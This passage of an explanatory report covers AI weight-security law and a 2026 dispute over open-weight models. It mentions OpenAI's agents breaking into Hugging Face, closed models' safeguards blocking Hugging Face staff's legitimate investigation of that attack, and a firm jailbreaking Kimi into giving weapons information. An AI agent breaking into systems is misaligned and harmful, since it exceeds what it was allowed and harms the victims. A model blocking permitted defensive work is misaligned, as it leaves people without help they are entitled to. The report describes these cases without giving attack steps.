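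Lawmakers have tried to avoid this by exempting smaller developers or smaller models. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these models have to publish a safety framework only if their annual revenue is above $500 million, and the framework must cover how they secure unreleased weights. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar design.

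These thresholds exempt different companies. A revenue threshold exempts a start-up even if its model is very powerful, while a computing threshold can cover a small company that trains one very large model. A fixed computing threshold will also cover more companies as chips become cheaper. Exemptions have a drawback for security, because a thief will choose the least protected company with a suitable model. If an exempt developer's model is nearly as good as the leader's, the leader's expensive protection delays the thief very little.

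### The dispute over open weights

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged officials not to impose premature restrictions. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

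The letter argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying to train one, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. It disputes that closed models are safer by default, because they can be breached or misused and can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. It says relying on a few closed models would also create "a small number of single points of failure". The signatories think wide access would help many teams find flaws and build safeguards, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They admit a developer can't control published weights or easily trace modified copies. They want the law to deal with unlawful copying through distillation without restricting the technique itself, which many developers use legitimately.

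Amodei replied on 27 July. He agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, and denied that Anthropic had ever sought to ban all open-weight models. He disagreed about the most capable models, because developers can't easily monitor how people use published weights and can't withdraw them if they turn out to be dangerous. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. For example, he feared that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He therefore proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

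A case that Anthropic disclosed later in 2026 supports his point about monitoring. Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", CBS News reports. Because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic oversees, the company could ban the accounts, report them and use what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The security firm Mindgard got an earlier version of Moonshot's Kimi to give dangerous information about weapons and attacks after a week's work. People can trick closed models too, but the developer of a closed model has a chance to notice and respond.

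A real example also supports the letter's claim about defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face staff tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models for part of the investigation. A developer could reduce this problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, but a small company may not have time to apply for that access in an emergency.

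Both sides had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models, and that many want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, which undercut their prices, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Anthropic's reported lobbying is in tension with Amodei's public statement that bans would not address his main concerns.

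Both positions allow a developer to publish its weaker models and guard its strongest. OpenAI, Google and Meta all offer open-weight models while keeping others closed. The letter's own warning that thieves can steal closed models is a reason to secure them better. The remaining disagreement, which weight security doesn't resolve, is about how capable a model has to be before nobody should publish it.
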